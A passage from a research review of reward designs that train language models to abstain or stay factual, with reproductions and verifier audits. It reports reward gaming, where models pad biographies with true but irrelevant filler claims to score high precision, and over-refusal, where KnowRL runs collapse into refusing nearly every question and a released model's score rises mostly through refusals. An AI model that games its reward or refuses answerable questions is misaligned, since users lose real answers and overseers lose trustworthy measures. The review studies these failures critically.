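The verifier mattered much more than these refinements. When a simple rule-based check replaced the language model that judged correctness, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. This is probably because the check rejected right answers that were worded differently, which pushed apparent success rates below the 0.5 threshold for answering. For example, if a check accepts only 60% of right answers, a question that the model gets right 80% of the time appears to have a 48% success rate, so abstaining has a higher expected reward. If a verifier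 accepts fewer than half of all right answers, and no wrong ones, abstaining has a higher expected reward on every question.

The gains shrink for stronger models. With documents, the ternary reward cut the average error rate of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 from 28.6% to 21.0%, while the share of correct answers rose only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that the ternary reward gives an abstention the same value on easy and hard questions. They estimate difficulty from p, the share of right answers among the attempts in the rollouts, and add 1 − 2p to each abstention's advantage. In the group with one right and five wrong answers, p is one-sixth, so each abstention's advantage rises from 0.71 to 1.37.

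The adjustment leaves the threshold at p = 0.5. Under the ternary reward, abstentions already have a positive advantage when p is below 0.5 and a negative one when it is above. The adjustment has the same sign as the advantage in each case, so it only increases the advantage's magnitude.

Pan and colleagues add the adjustment after GRPO has computed the advantages. Changing the reward would raise the group mean on hard questions and so weaken the signal for the rare correct answers. When they tried changing the reward, average accuracy fell by 0.76 points and the abstention score rose by only 0.15.

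The measured benefit of the final method is small. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, which includes questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains with the share of abstentions that were justified. With Llama, their method beat the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If each dataset were a coin toss, a result at least that good would occur more than a third of the time. The method's average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for the ternary reward.

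Each result comes from a single training run, so variation between runs could explain why a weaker adjustment, with 1 − 2p multiplied by 0.3, gave worse results than either no adjustment or a stronger one. Pan and colleagues also report conflicting averages. The highest F1 in their comparison of adjustment strengths is 71.9, but the plain ternary reward scores 72.45 in another comparison.

### Low and high thresholds on hard questions

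A small reward for abstaining can prevent many wrong answers. Wang and colleagues gave an abstention a reward of 0.1, which makes guessing the better choice unless the model's chance of being right is under 10%. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% and its right answers from 2.7% to 1.8%. (These figures are for the version that also checked a summary of the reasoning.) Of the questions it attempted, the share it got right rose from about 4% to 12%, just above the 10% threshold. MiMo-7B's share rose from about 4% to 13%.

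On the easier TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, and its right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. Part of that rise may come from training on questions from TriviaQA's training set. Wang and colleagues also observed that MiMo's error rate on TriviaQA dropped steeply in the first 40 training steps, and that its accuracy began to climb only after the error rate had levelled off.

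KnowRL's higher threshold had a less selective effect. Ren and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 300 SimpleQA questions. Their percentages correspond to 5 right answers, 234 wrong ones and 61 refusals before training. After training, the model still had 5 right answers, but wrong ones fell to 173 and refusals rose to 122. It improved only by refusing more questions. The same model trained with the TruthRL reward had 4 right answers, 183 wrong ones and 113 refusals.

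The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.67 could hardly have produced different results here. A model that answers 2% of the questions correctly has a chance of being right far below both thresholds on nearly every question, so it would maximize either reward by refusing almost everything. The model still attempted about 60% of the questions, so training stopped well short of that maximum, although some of Amatya and colleagues' re-runs of KnowRL ended in near-total refusal.

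KnowRL training had mixed effects on reasoning. On GPQA's hardest subset, the distilled model's accuracy fell from 40.9% to 36.9%, while Skywork-OR1-7B's rose from 37.4% to 42.4%.

### When an abstention earns full marks

Binary RAR's threshold is 1, so its reward never favours answering over abstaining, even when the model is certain. A model that said "I don't know" to everything would earn the maximum reward. Only the KL penalty in the training objective favours continuing to answer. Tong Chen et al. argue that the smallest change that raises the reward is to keep the answers the model is confident of and abstain on the rest.

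Their test results for Qwen3-8B fit that description. They prompted the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain, except in the forced-answer test. The shares of correct answers and the abstention rates before training are calculated from their other figures.

| Test | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Correct among attempts (%) | Correct when forced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
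| PopQA, after | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 | 40.2 | 20.6 |
| GPQA, before | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 | 49.4 | 48.2 |
| GPQA, after | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 60.9 | 48.8 |

The share of questions the model answered correctly fell by 2.4 points on PopQA, a relative drop of 12%, and by 4.6 points on GPQA, a relative drop of 9%. The share it answered wrongly fell by 44.4 points on PopQA and 21.7 on GPQA. Had it abstained on the same number of extra questions at random, it would have lost about 51% of its right answers on PopQA and 27% on GPQA.

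Forced-answer accuracy hardly changed, so the model retained its knowledge. Requiring an answer to every PopQA question raised accuracy by only 2.6 points, although the model had abstained on 55.2% of the questions. On GPQA, where the model had abstained on 27.5%, accuracy rose by 4.6 points. About 17% of those added answers were correct, which is worse than random guessing among four options, so the model had withheld little knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B's forced-answer accuracy stayed at 16.4% on PopQA but fell from 44.2% to 42.6% on GPQA.

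The KL penalty probably does not explain why the model kept answering so often. Suppose training can change how often the model abstains on a question but cannot teach it the answer. By the formula for the theoretical optimum, answering then remains the more likely choice only if

p > 1 − β × log(1/s),

where s is the starting model's probability of abstaining and is small. With β at 0.001 and s at one in a thousand, the threshold is 0.993. The trained model was right on only 40.2% of its PopQA attempts, so it was answering many questions on which this formula favours abstaining.

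Other features of the training are more plausible explanations. The prompts were chat requests that called for facts, and a model may seldom abstain outright on such requests. GRPO can reinforce an abstention only when one appears among the rollouts. A group that contains only right answers and abstentions gives no signal, because every response in it earns a reward of 1. Longer training, or training on short questions, could therefore produce a more evasive model at the same β.

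The results also look different if each wrong answer cancels out a right one. On PopQA, training raises the score (right answers minus wrong ones) from −50.8 to −8.8 points, but a model that always abstained would score 0. On GPQA, the score rises from −1.2 to 15.9.

Qwen3-8B learned to abstain without a binary reward. After training on VeriScore, it gave wrong answers to 43.6% of PopQA questions, down from 71.2%. Its accuracy when forced to answer was only 19.6%, so it must have abstained on roughly a third or more of the questions. Tong Chen et al. do not publish the split between correct answers and abstentions, so it is unclear how selectively the model abstained.

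A model that admits ignorance when instructed to may not do so without the instruction. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues included an instruction to say "I don't know" in half of their training prompts and removed it from every test prompt. Accuracy on the unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They recommend that developers put such an instruction in the system prompt, the text placed before every conversation.

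### Stating a confidence instead of abstaining

A model can also answer every question and say how likely it is to be right. The user or developer then chooses the threshold, and can change it without retraining. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with a graded reward. The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

R = y − (q − y)²,

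where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 0.1, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one −0.01.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, so the reward favors honest confidence. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the reward also favors the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that this second property depends on the penalty having a limit. A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but it has no upper bound. With it, a deliberately wrong answer at a confidence of 0 would earn 0, which is more than an honest attempt earns on average when its chance of being right is under about 65%.

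Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Some of the relevant paragraphs had been removed, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for training on correctness alone and 39.7% before training. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone.

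A model that was right 62% of the time could achieve a small gap by stating 62% confidence on every question, even though its confidence would not separate right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues therefore measured how often a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one. This happened 69% of the time with their method and 50% of the time, no better than chance, with training on correctness alone. The separation is modest even with their method, which limits how well any threshold based on these confidences could work.

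On six other question sets, including GSM8K and GPQA, accuracy averaged 53.3% before training, 53.9% after training with the correctness reward and 56.2% after training with the confidence reward. The confidence gap after training with the confidence reward was 0.21, which was larger than on HotpotQA but less than half the 0.46 after training with the correctness reward.

The graded reward did not reduce accuracy, even though these runs had no KL penalty. As in the forgetting studies, the reward required a right answer. The experiment covers only questions with a reference answer and does not test chat quality or long answers. In one variant, however, the team had the model imitate 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty before training it on mathematics, and its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly. The team attributes this drop to forgetting caused by the imitation stage.

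Wei and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated model will state falsehoods if it always answers. Whether this matters depends on how an application uses the model's confidence scores. It can hide every answer that scores below 0.5, which has the same effect as a model that abstains. But if it shows the answers without their scores, readers see the false ones with no warning.

Wei and colleagues describe a more recent variant, *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2026), which rewards log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, with no separate term for correctness. If training could also change the answers, this reward alone would not favor a right answer given with full confidence over a wrong answer given with zero confidence.

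Another method makes the threshold part of the input. As Pan and colleagues describe it, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have the user specify a value t between 0 and 1, and give the model a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above t, so in principle a single model could guess freely in a quiz and abstain on a medical question unless it was nearly certain.

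## Do the results hold when others measure them?

Almost every result so far comes from the team that designed the reward, trained the model and chose the tests. Sceptics argue that the factuality gains are too fragile for anyone to judge how much they weaken a model's other skills. If training did not make a model more accurate, a steady coding score may only mean that the training changed very little.

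The main evidence for this view comes from Amatya and colleagues, who published re-runs of five methods in October 2026, including FLAME, KnowRL and the reward from Xilun Chen et al. The fourth method is FactAlign, from Chao-Wei Huang and Yun-Nung Chen (2024), which labels an answer desirable if its factuality score is above the model's average and undesirable otherwise. The fifth is FAITH, from Dong and colleagues (2026), which estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question, writes that estimate into the prompt, and adjusts the reward to match.

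Amatya and colleagues first repeated each of five methods in its original setup, then trained the same model with each method and compared the results. They could not fully reproduce any method's original results, and in the comparison on the same model, no method gave a substantial gain over the untrained model. They did not test Binary RAR.

### Repeating the original experiments

| Method | Quantity | Published | Re-run |
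|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Lead over standard alignment on biographies (FActScore) | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME | AlpacaEval win rate against standard alignment | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained | Change in factuality score | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL, released model | Right answers among attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| Xilun Chen et al. | Precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
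| FAITH | Average gain in precision | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

FLAME is the most relevant to whether training for truth weakens other skills, because Lin and colleagues had concluded that it made the model more truthful without weakening instruction following. The re-run used the same 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. FLAME again beat standard alignment on biographies, by 54.2 to 51.6, but its answers won only 37.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons, or 38.6% after a correction for length.

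Most of that deficit seems to predate the factuality reward. FLAME first trains the model to imitate chosen answers, in a supervised stage, and then applies DPO to ranked pairs. After the supervised stage alone, the FLAME model won 19.3% of comparisons with the fully trained standard model, while the standard model at the same stage won 26.1%. On a log-odds scale, that gap is about three-quarters as large as the final one.

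Amatya and colleagues also built the data for FLAME's supervised stage differently from Lin and colleagues, and they used substitute reward models and a substitute judge. Because they did only one training run, they could not tell how much of the loss came from these substitutions.

KnowRL proved unstable in re-runs. Ren and colleagues give a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ in their paper, but their released code sets it to 10⁻⁴. Every re-run at the higher rate, and every re-run without the supervised first stage, ended with the model refusing at least 96% of questions. With the supervised stage and the lower rate, refusals stayed near 0.2% over 150 steps.

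KnowRL's answering threshold of two-thirds favours refusal on hard questions, which helps explain both outcomes. The supervised stage cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7% on a 300-question test, leaving GRPO few refusals to reinforce. The stable run may have avoided collapse because the model rarely refused.

The released KnowRL model's score on 500 SimpleQA questions rose about as much as Ren and colleagues had reported. But the score leaves out refusals, which rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and the number of right answers fell from nine to two.

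FactAlign's released model is the best example of a gain that held. On 190 prompts, it averaged 32.4 supported and 12.0 unsupported claims per answer, compared with 30.5 and 14.7 for its starting model. Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model with FactAlign, and it got worse. They had left out the general preference data that the original method mixes in, and Huang and Chen also saw a small loss without it. FactAlign's improvement therefore seems to depend on the general data as well as the factuality labels.

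The re-run of Xilun Chen et al. is weak evidence about how well their method works with full training. It lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. The average reward barely changed. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on fact-seeking instructions, while the number of supported claims fell on both. Before evaluating the model, Amatya and colleagues had predicted a gain far below the published one.

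### Five methods on one model

For the common comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once with each method, again using small adapters. The short-answer tests were 1,000 SimpleQA questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. The last column below gives accuracy after the supervised stage, before any factuality reward or preference training. FactAlign has no separate supervised stage.

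| Method | SimpleQA, right (%) | SimpleQA, wrong (%) | TruthfulQA, right (%) | TruthfulQA, wrong (%) | TruthfulQA, right after supervised stage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 15.4 | 41.6 | 47.6 | – |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 11.7 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 43.1 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 15.5 | 43.5 | 45.4 | – |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 14.6 | 40.3 | 47.3 | 40.1 |
| Xilun Chen et al. | 5.2 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 40.1 | 23.6 |
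| FAITH | 4.9 | 95.1 | 17.0 | 80.1 | 16.5 |

On TruthfulQA, FAITH lost about 25 points of accuracy and the method of Xilun Chen et al. lost about 18. Both losses were already there after the supervised stage, which suggests that factuality training did not cause them. Among the four methods with a separate supervised stage, the later training changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points on either test.

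FAITH's supervised stage trains the model to imitate very short reference answers, and it cut the average biography from 274 words to three. Xilun Chen et al. use their supervised stage to teach a format that separates reasoning from the answer. Their model used this format in 83% of biographies but in under 1% of TruthfulQA answers. On SimpleQA, its answers were almost five times as long as the untrained model's.

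The training also changed how often the Xilun Chen et al. model answered. On TruthfulQA, abstentions rose from 10.8% to 36.8%, which accounts for part of the lost accuracy, but accuracy on the questions it attempted also fell, from 46.6% to 36.6%. On SimpleQA, abstentions fell from 81.2% to 41.4%, and wrong answers more than tripled. Without a test that requires the model to answer every question, we cannot tell how much knowledge it lost.

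These results fit the research on forgetting, in which supervised imitation damaged other skills more than reinforcement learning did. But they are poor evidence about whether a factuality reward damages other skills, because the stage that used the reward had so little effect.

The long-answer tests lead to the same conclusion. After the supervised stage, further training changed precision and the combined score of precision and recall by less than three points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4%, and averaged 0.4 supported claims per answer.

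The only other significant improvement came from Xilun Chen et al.'s reward. After Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, the model trained with this reward had a combined score on biographies 0.017 above the untrained model's. The gain was no longer significant when they raised the number of claims needed for full recall from 20 to 23. A test that can detect a change this small would also have detected precision gains close to the 20 points that Xilun Chen et al. published. Short training with small adapters therefore did not produce those gains, but full training still might.

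Amatya and colleagues also conclude that the choice of reward matters more than the choice between reinforcement learning and training on fixed pairs. Their experiment offers limited support for this, since neither kind of training changed the model much after the supervised stage. They also did not test the model on arithmetic, programming or general chat.

### True claims that do not answer the question

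*Core* (2024) describes an extreme case of padding, in which a biography of Joe Biden repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and receives a perfect precision score.

Amatya and colleagues define filler claims as claims that are true but irrelevant to the prompt. They found at least one filler claim in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with Xilun Chen et al.'s reward. When asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term.

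The relevance term adds at most 0.1, which is too little to correct such a score. An answer about the right person with a typical precision of 35% would earn about 0.45 in total. The Suarez answer came from a first run that left out the relevance term. A second run with the full reward gave similar results on every test.

Filler appeared in 36% of this model's biographies, the lowest share among the models that wrote long answers. The highest was about 46%. The model averaged 1.1 filler claims per biography, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model, so the 36% figure does not show that the reward taught it to add filler. On fact-seeking instructions, however, it averaged 4.4 filler claims, compared with 4.0 for the untrained model.

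Amatya and colleagues found that an answer's reward rises with its number of filler claims, so models still have an incentive to pad. Xilun Chen et al. trained for much longer and saw padding increase when they rewarded detail but not relevance. The re-run may have been too short for padding to develop.

### How the scoring method changes the score

Small decisions about scoring often changed the results more than the training did:

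| Change in scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Give credit only for relevant claims | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on fact-seeking instructions |
| Check biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search | Precision falls by about 20 points |
| Exclude answers without claims instead of giving them zero | FAITH's precision on fact-seeking instructions rises from 10% to 78% |
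| Set the recall target K from a different group of models | The combined score shifts by more than 10 points |
| Replace GPT-4o with an open model as judge | Up to a third of TruthfulQA grades change |

Changing the evidence also changed the ranking. On biographies, Xilun Chen et al.'s model had slightly lower precision than the untrained model when the evidence came from web search, but significantly higher precision when it came from each person's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web search supported.

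Thinner evidence would usually make Binary RAR more lenient, because it penalizes only contradictions.

Even with the same evidence, the software that extracts claims is inconsistent. Two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. It sometimes counted a song title alone as a claim, or counted nearly identical claims separately. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) also cites earlier work showing that precision scores depend on how the software divides the text.

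Two of the researchers in the reproduction study independently labelled 300 claims to check VeriScore against human judgment. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it tends to underestimate precision. Correcting for these errors would raise the untrained model's precision on biographies from 35% to about 57%.

That correction is rough because the researchers chose a sample balanced across the scorer's labels, and the two rates exclude claims on which they disagreed. They agreed on 78% of the claims both assessed. If the underestimate is similar for every model, comparisons between models may still hold.

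A reward given only when every claim is supported would be very sensitive to false rejections. By the same calculation, VeriScore rejects about 40% of the supported claims in these biographies. If those mistakes were independent, an answer with ten claims, all supported, would pass less than 1% of the time. The audit did not measure how often a verifier wrongly reports a contradiction, which is the corresponding error for Binary RAR.

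*NewsBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in an AI judge of news reporting, which was more reliable when it confirmed a claim than when it called one false. Experts agreed only moderately with each other, and about 85% of the judge's "false" labels were correct or defensible. Some of a judge's apparent mistakes may therefore reflect real disagreement about the evidence.

Errors like these do more harm when the same kind of judge supplies the training reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, points out that mistakes become systematic when no independent source checks the reward. In one of its examples, a model learned from the majority vote among its own answers. The reward's accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

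Before using a factuality verifier as a reward, developers could check that adding phrases with no factual content does not change its score. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) describes such a test for summaries.

### An independent run of Binary RAR

*Only Say What You Know* (May 2026) provides the most direct outside evidence on Binary RAR. Wen Luo, Guangyue Peng and colleagues used Binary RAR as a baseline for their own method, and also trained the same models with a VeriScore reward that combines precision, detail and relevance. Tong Chen et al. appear to have compared Binary RAR only with a precision reward, so the newer comparison is closer to a test against the full reward of Xilun Chen et al.

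The results below are averages over five benchmarks of long factual answers. Luo and colleagues do not report claim counts, so the nearest substitute is recall, which rises with the number of supported claims.

| Model | Precision, untrained (%) | Precision, VeriScore reward (%) | Precision, Binary RAR (%) | Recall, untrained (%) | Recall, VeriScore reward (%) | Recall, Binary RAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
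| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 63.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 79.4 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 80.7 |

Neither reward was consistently better. Binary RAR had higher precision on two of the five models, and the VeriScore reward did on the other three. Their combined scores differed by less than 0.7 points on every model.

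Binary RAR's largest advantage over the VeriScore reward was on Qwen3-8B, where its precision averaged 2.4 points higher across five benchmarks. Nearly all of that gain came from Factory, a set of difficult prompts checked by people, where its precision was 67.6%, compared with 56.9% for VeriScore. Its recall on Factory was about 11 points lower. On the other four benchmarks, the average difference in precision was 0.3 points.

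The gains were also far smaller than those in the original papers. Tong Chen et al. reported that Binary RAR cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate on long answers by 24 points. When Luo and colleagues tested it, precision rose by 2.4 points. Xilun Chen et al. reported a 23-point gain in precision for Llama-3.1-8B, while the VeriScore reward tested by Luo and colleagues added 0.1 points. The studies use different benchmarks and scorers, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

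The scorer could register a larger improvement. Luo and colleagues train a model to mark the steps in its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then write an answer from the reliable ones. This raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 60.2% to 70.8%, though recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%.

More likely, they trained the two baselines too briefly or with poor settings. They do not report the KL coefficient or the number of training steps for either baseline, or the weights on detail and relevance in the VeriScore reward. Because they were developing a competing method, they also had less reason to tune the baselines. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence that the two rewards are equally good when well tuned.

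Recall on the two Llama models rose by 10 to 13 points under both rewards. Luo and colleagues had first fine-tuned these models to write out their reasoning, which may have caused the increase, so the result may not be evidence against the worry that an all-or-nothing reward makes answers less detailed. On Factory, Llama-3.1-8B's precision fell by about eight points and its recall rose by more than 20 under both rewards. Because the two rewards are very different, such similar changes suggest a shared cause. The Qwen models skipped the extra fine-tuning, and their recall changed much less.

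The study provides little evidence about lost skills. Luo and colleagues also tested on PopQA, GPQA and a set of chat questions called Vicuna, and report that their method beat the baselines on the first two. They do not discuss whether either baseline did worse than the untrained model, and they did not test arithmetic, programming or instruction following.

### Other all-or-nothing checks

Two more studies compare a strict reward with a graded one, though neither uses Binary RAR.

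*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, the critic, to pick out the claim in an answer most likely to be false. A checker tests only that claim, and the answer earns 1 if the claim is correct and 0 otherwise. A perfect critic would pick a false claim whenever the answer contained one, so the reward would be the same as if the checker tested every claim and required all of them to be true.

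They compared this with Tian and colleagues' method, which checks every claim and ranks answers by precision. The results below are for eight-sentence biographies.

| Model and training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B**, untrained | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9 |
| Every claim, graded | 20.7 | 6.0 | 77.5 |
| One suspect claim, right or wrong | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7 |
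| **Qwen3-8B**, untrained | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3 |
| Every claim, graded | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7 |
| One suspect claim, right or wrong | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9 |

Both kinds of reward removed most of the incorrect facts from Qwen3-8B's responses while increasing the number of correct ones. The prompts fixed the number of sentences, which made it harder for the models to raise their rewards by writing less. This suggests that some of the content lost under all-or-nothing rewards is lost because the model can choose how much to write.

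The differences between the two rewards are small given that the test covers only 50 people, and the comparison measures no skills beyond writing biographies. The single-claim method has a clearer advantage in the number of checks it needs. On Qwen3-8B it needed about 77,000, compared with 439,000 for the graded method.

*MARCH* (2026) reports a larger advantage for a zero-tolerance reward on tasks with supplied documents. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39.8 across seven tests before training, 51.9 after training with a graded reward based on error rate, and 59.0 after training with the zero-tolerance reward, which is either −1 or 0. The zero-tolerance reward led to higher scores on all seven tests, including three that require combining facts. On HotpotQA, one of these three, the score rose from 35.0 to 52.0 with the graded reward and to 54.8 with the zero-tolerance reward.

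A model could not have achieved those gains in question answering just by leaving things out. But these tasks mainly measure faithfulness to a document in the prompt, so they do not show that a strict reward would work equally well against extrinsic hallucinations.

### Larger models

Most of these experiments use models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The largest Binary RAR run among them used Qwen3-14B and raised precision by 1.1 points and recall by 0.8. The VeriScore reward did slightly better on both.

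The evidence from larger models is about other methods. It includes the FLAME re-run and Wei and colleagues' test of a ternary reward, both on Llama models with 70 billion parameters.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also improves recall of facts in larger models, with tests on Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters. Its results were similar when it replaced GRPO with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. The tests use short factual questions, so they don't measure whether long answers stay complete or whether chat quality holds.

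In theory, stronger models should lose less of their other skills when trained with all-or-nothing rewards, because they already pass more often and have less to change. The KL distance to the closest model that always passes is 1.6 for a model that initially passes 20% of the time and 0.5 for one that passes 60% of the time. Testing this would require training several sizes of the same model with Binary RAR and comparing their other skills at the same reduction in errors.
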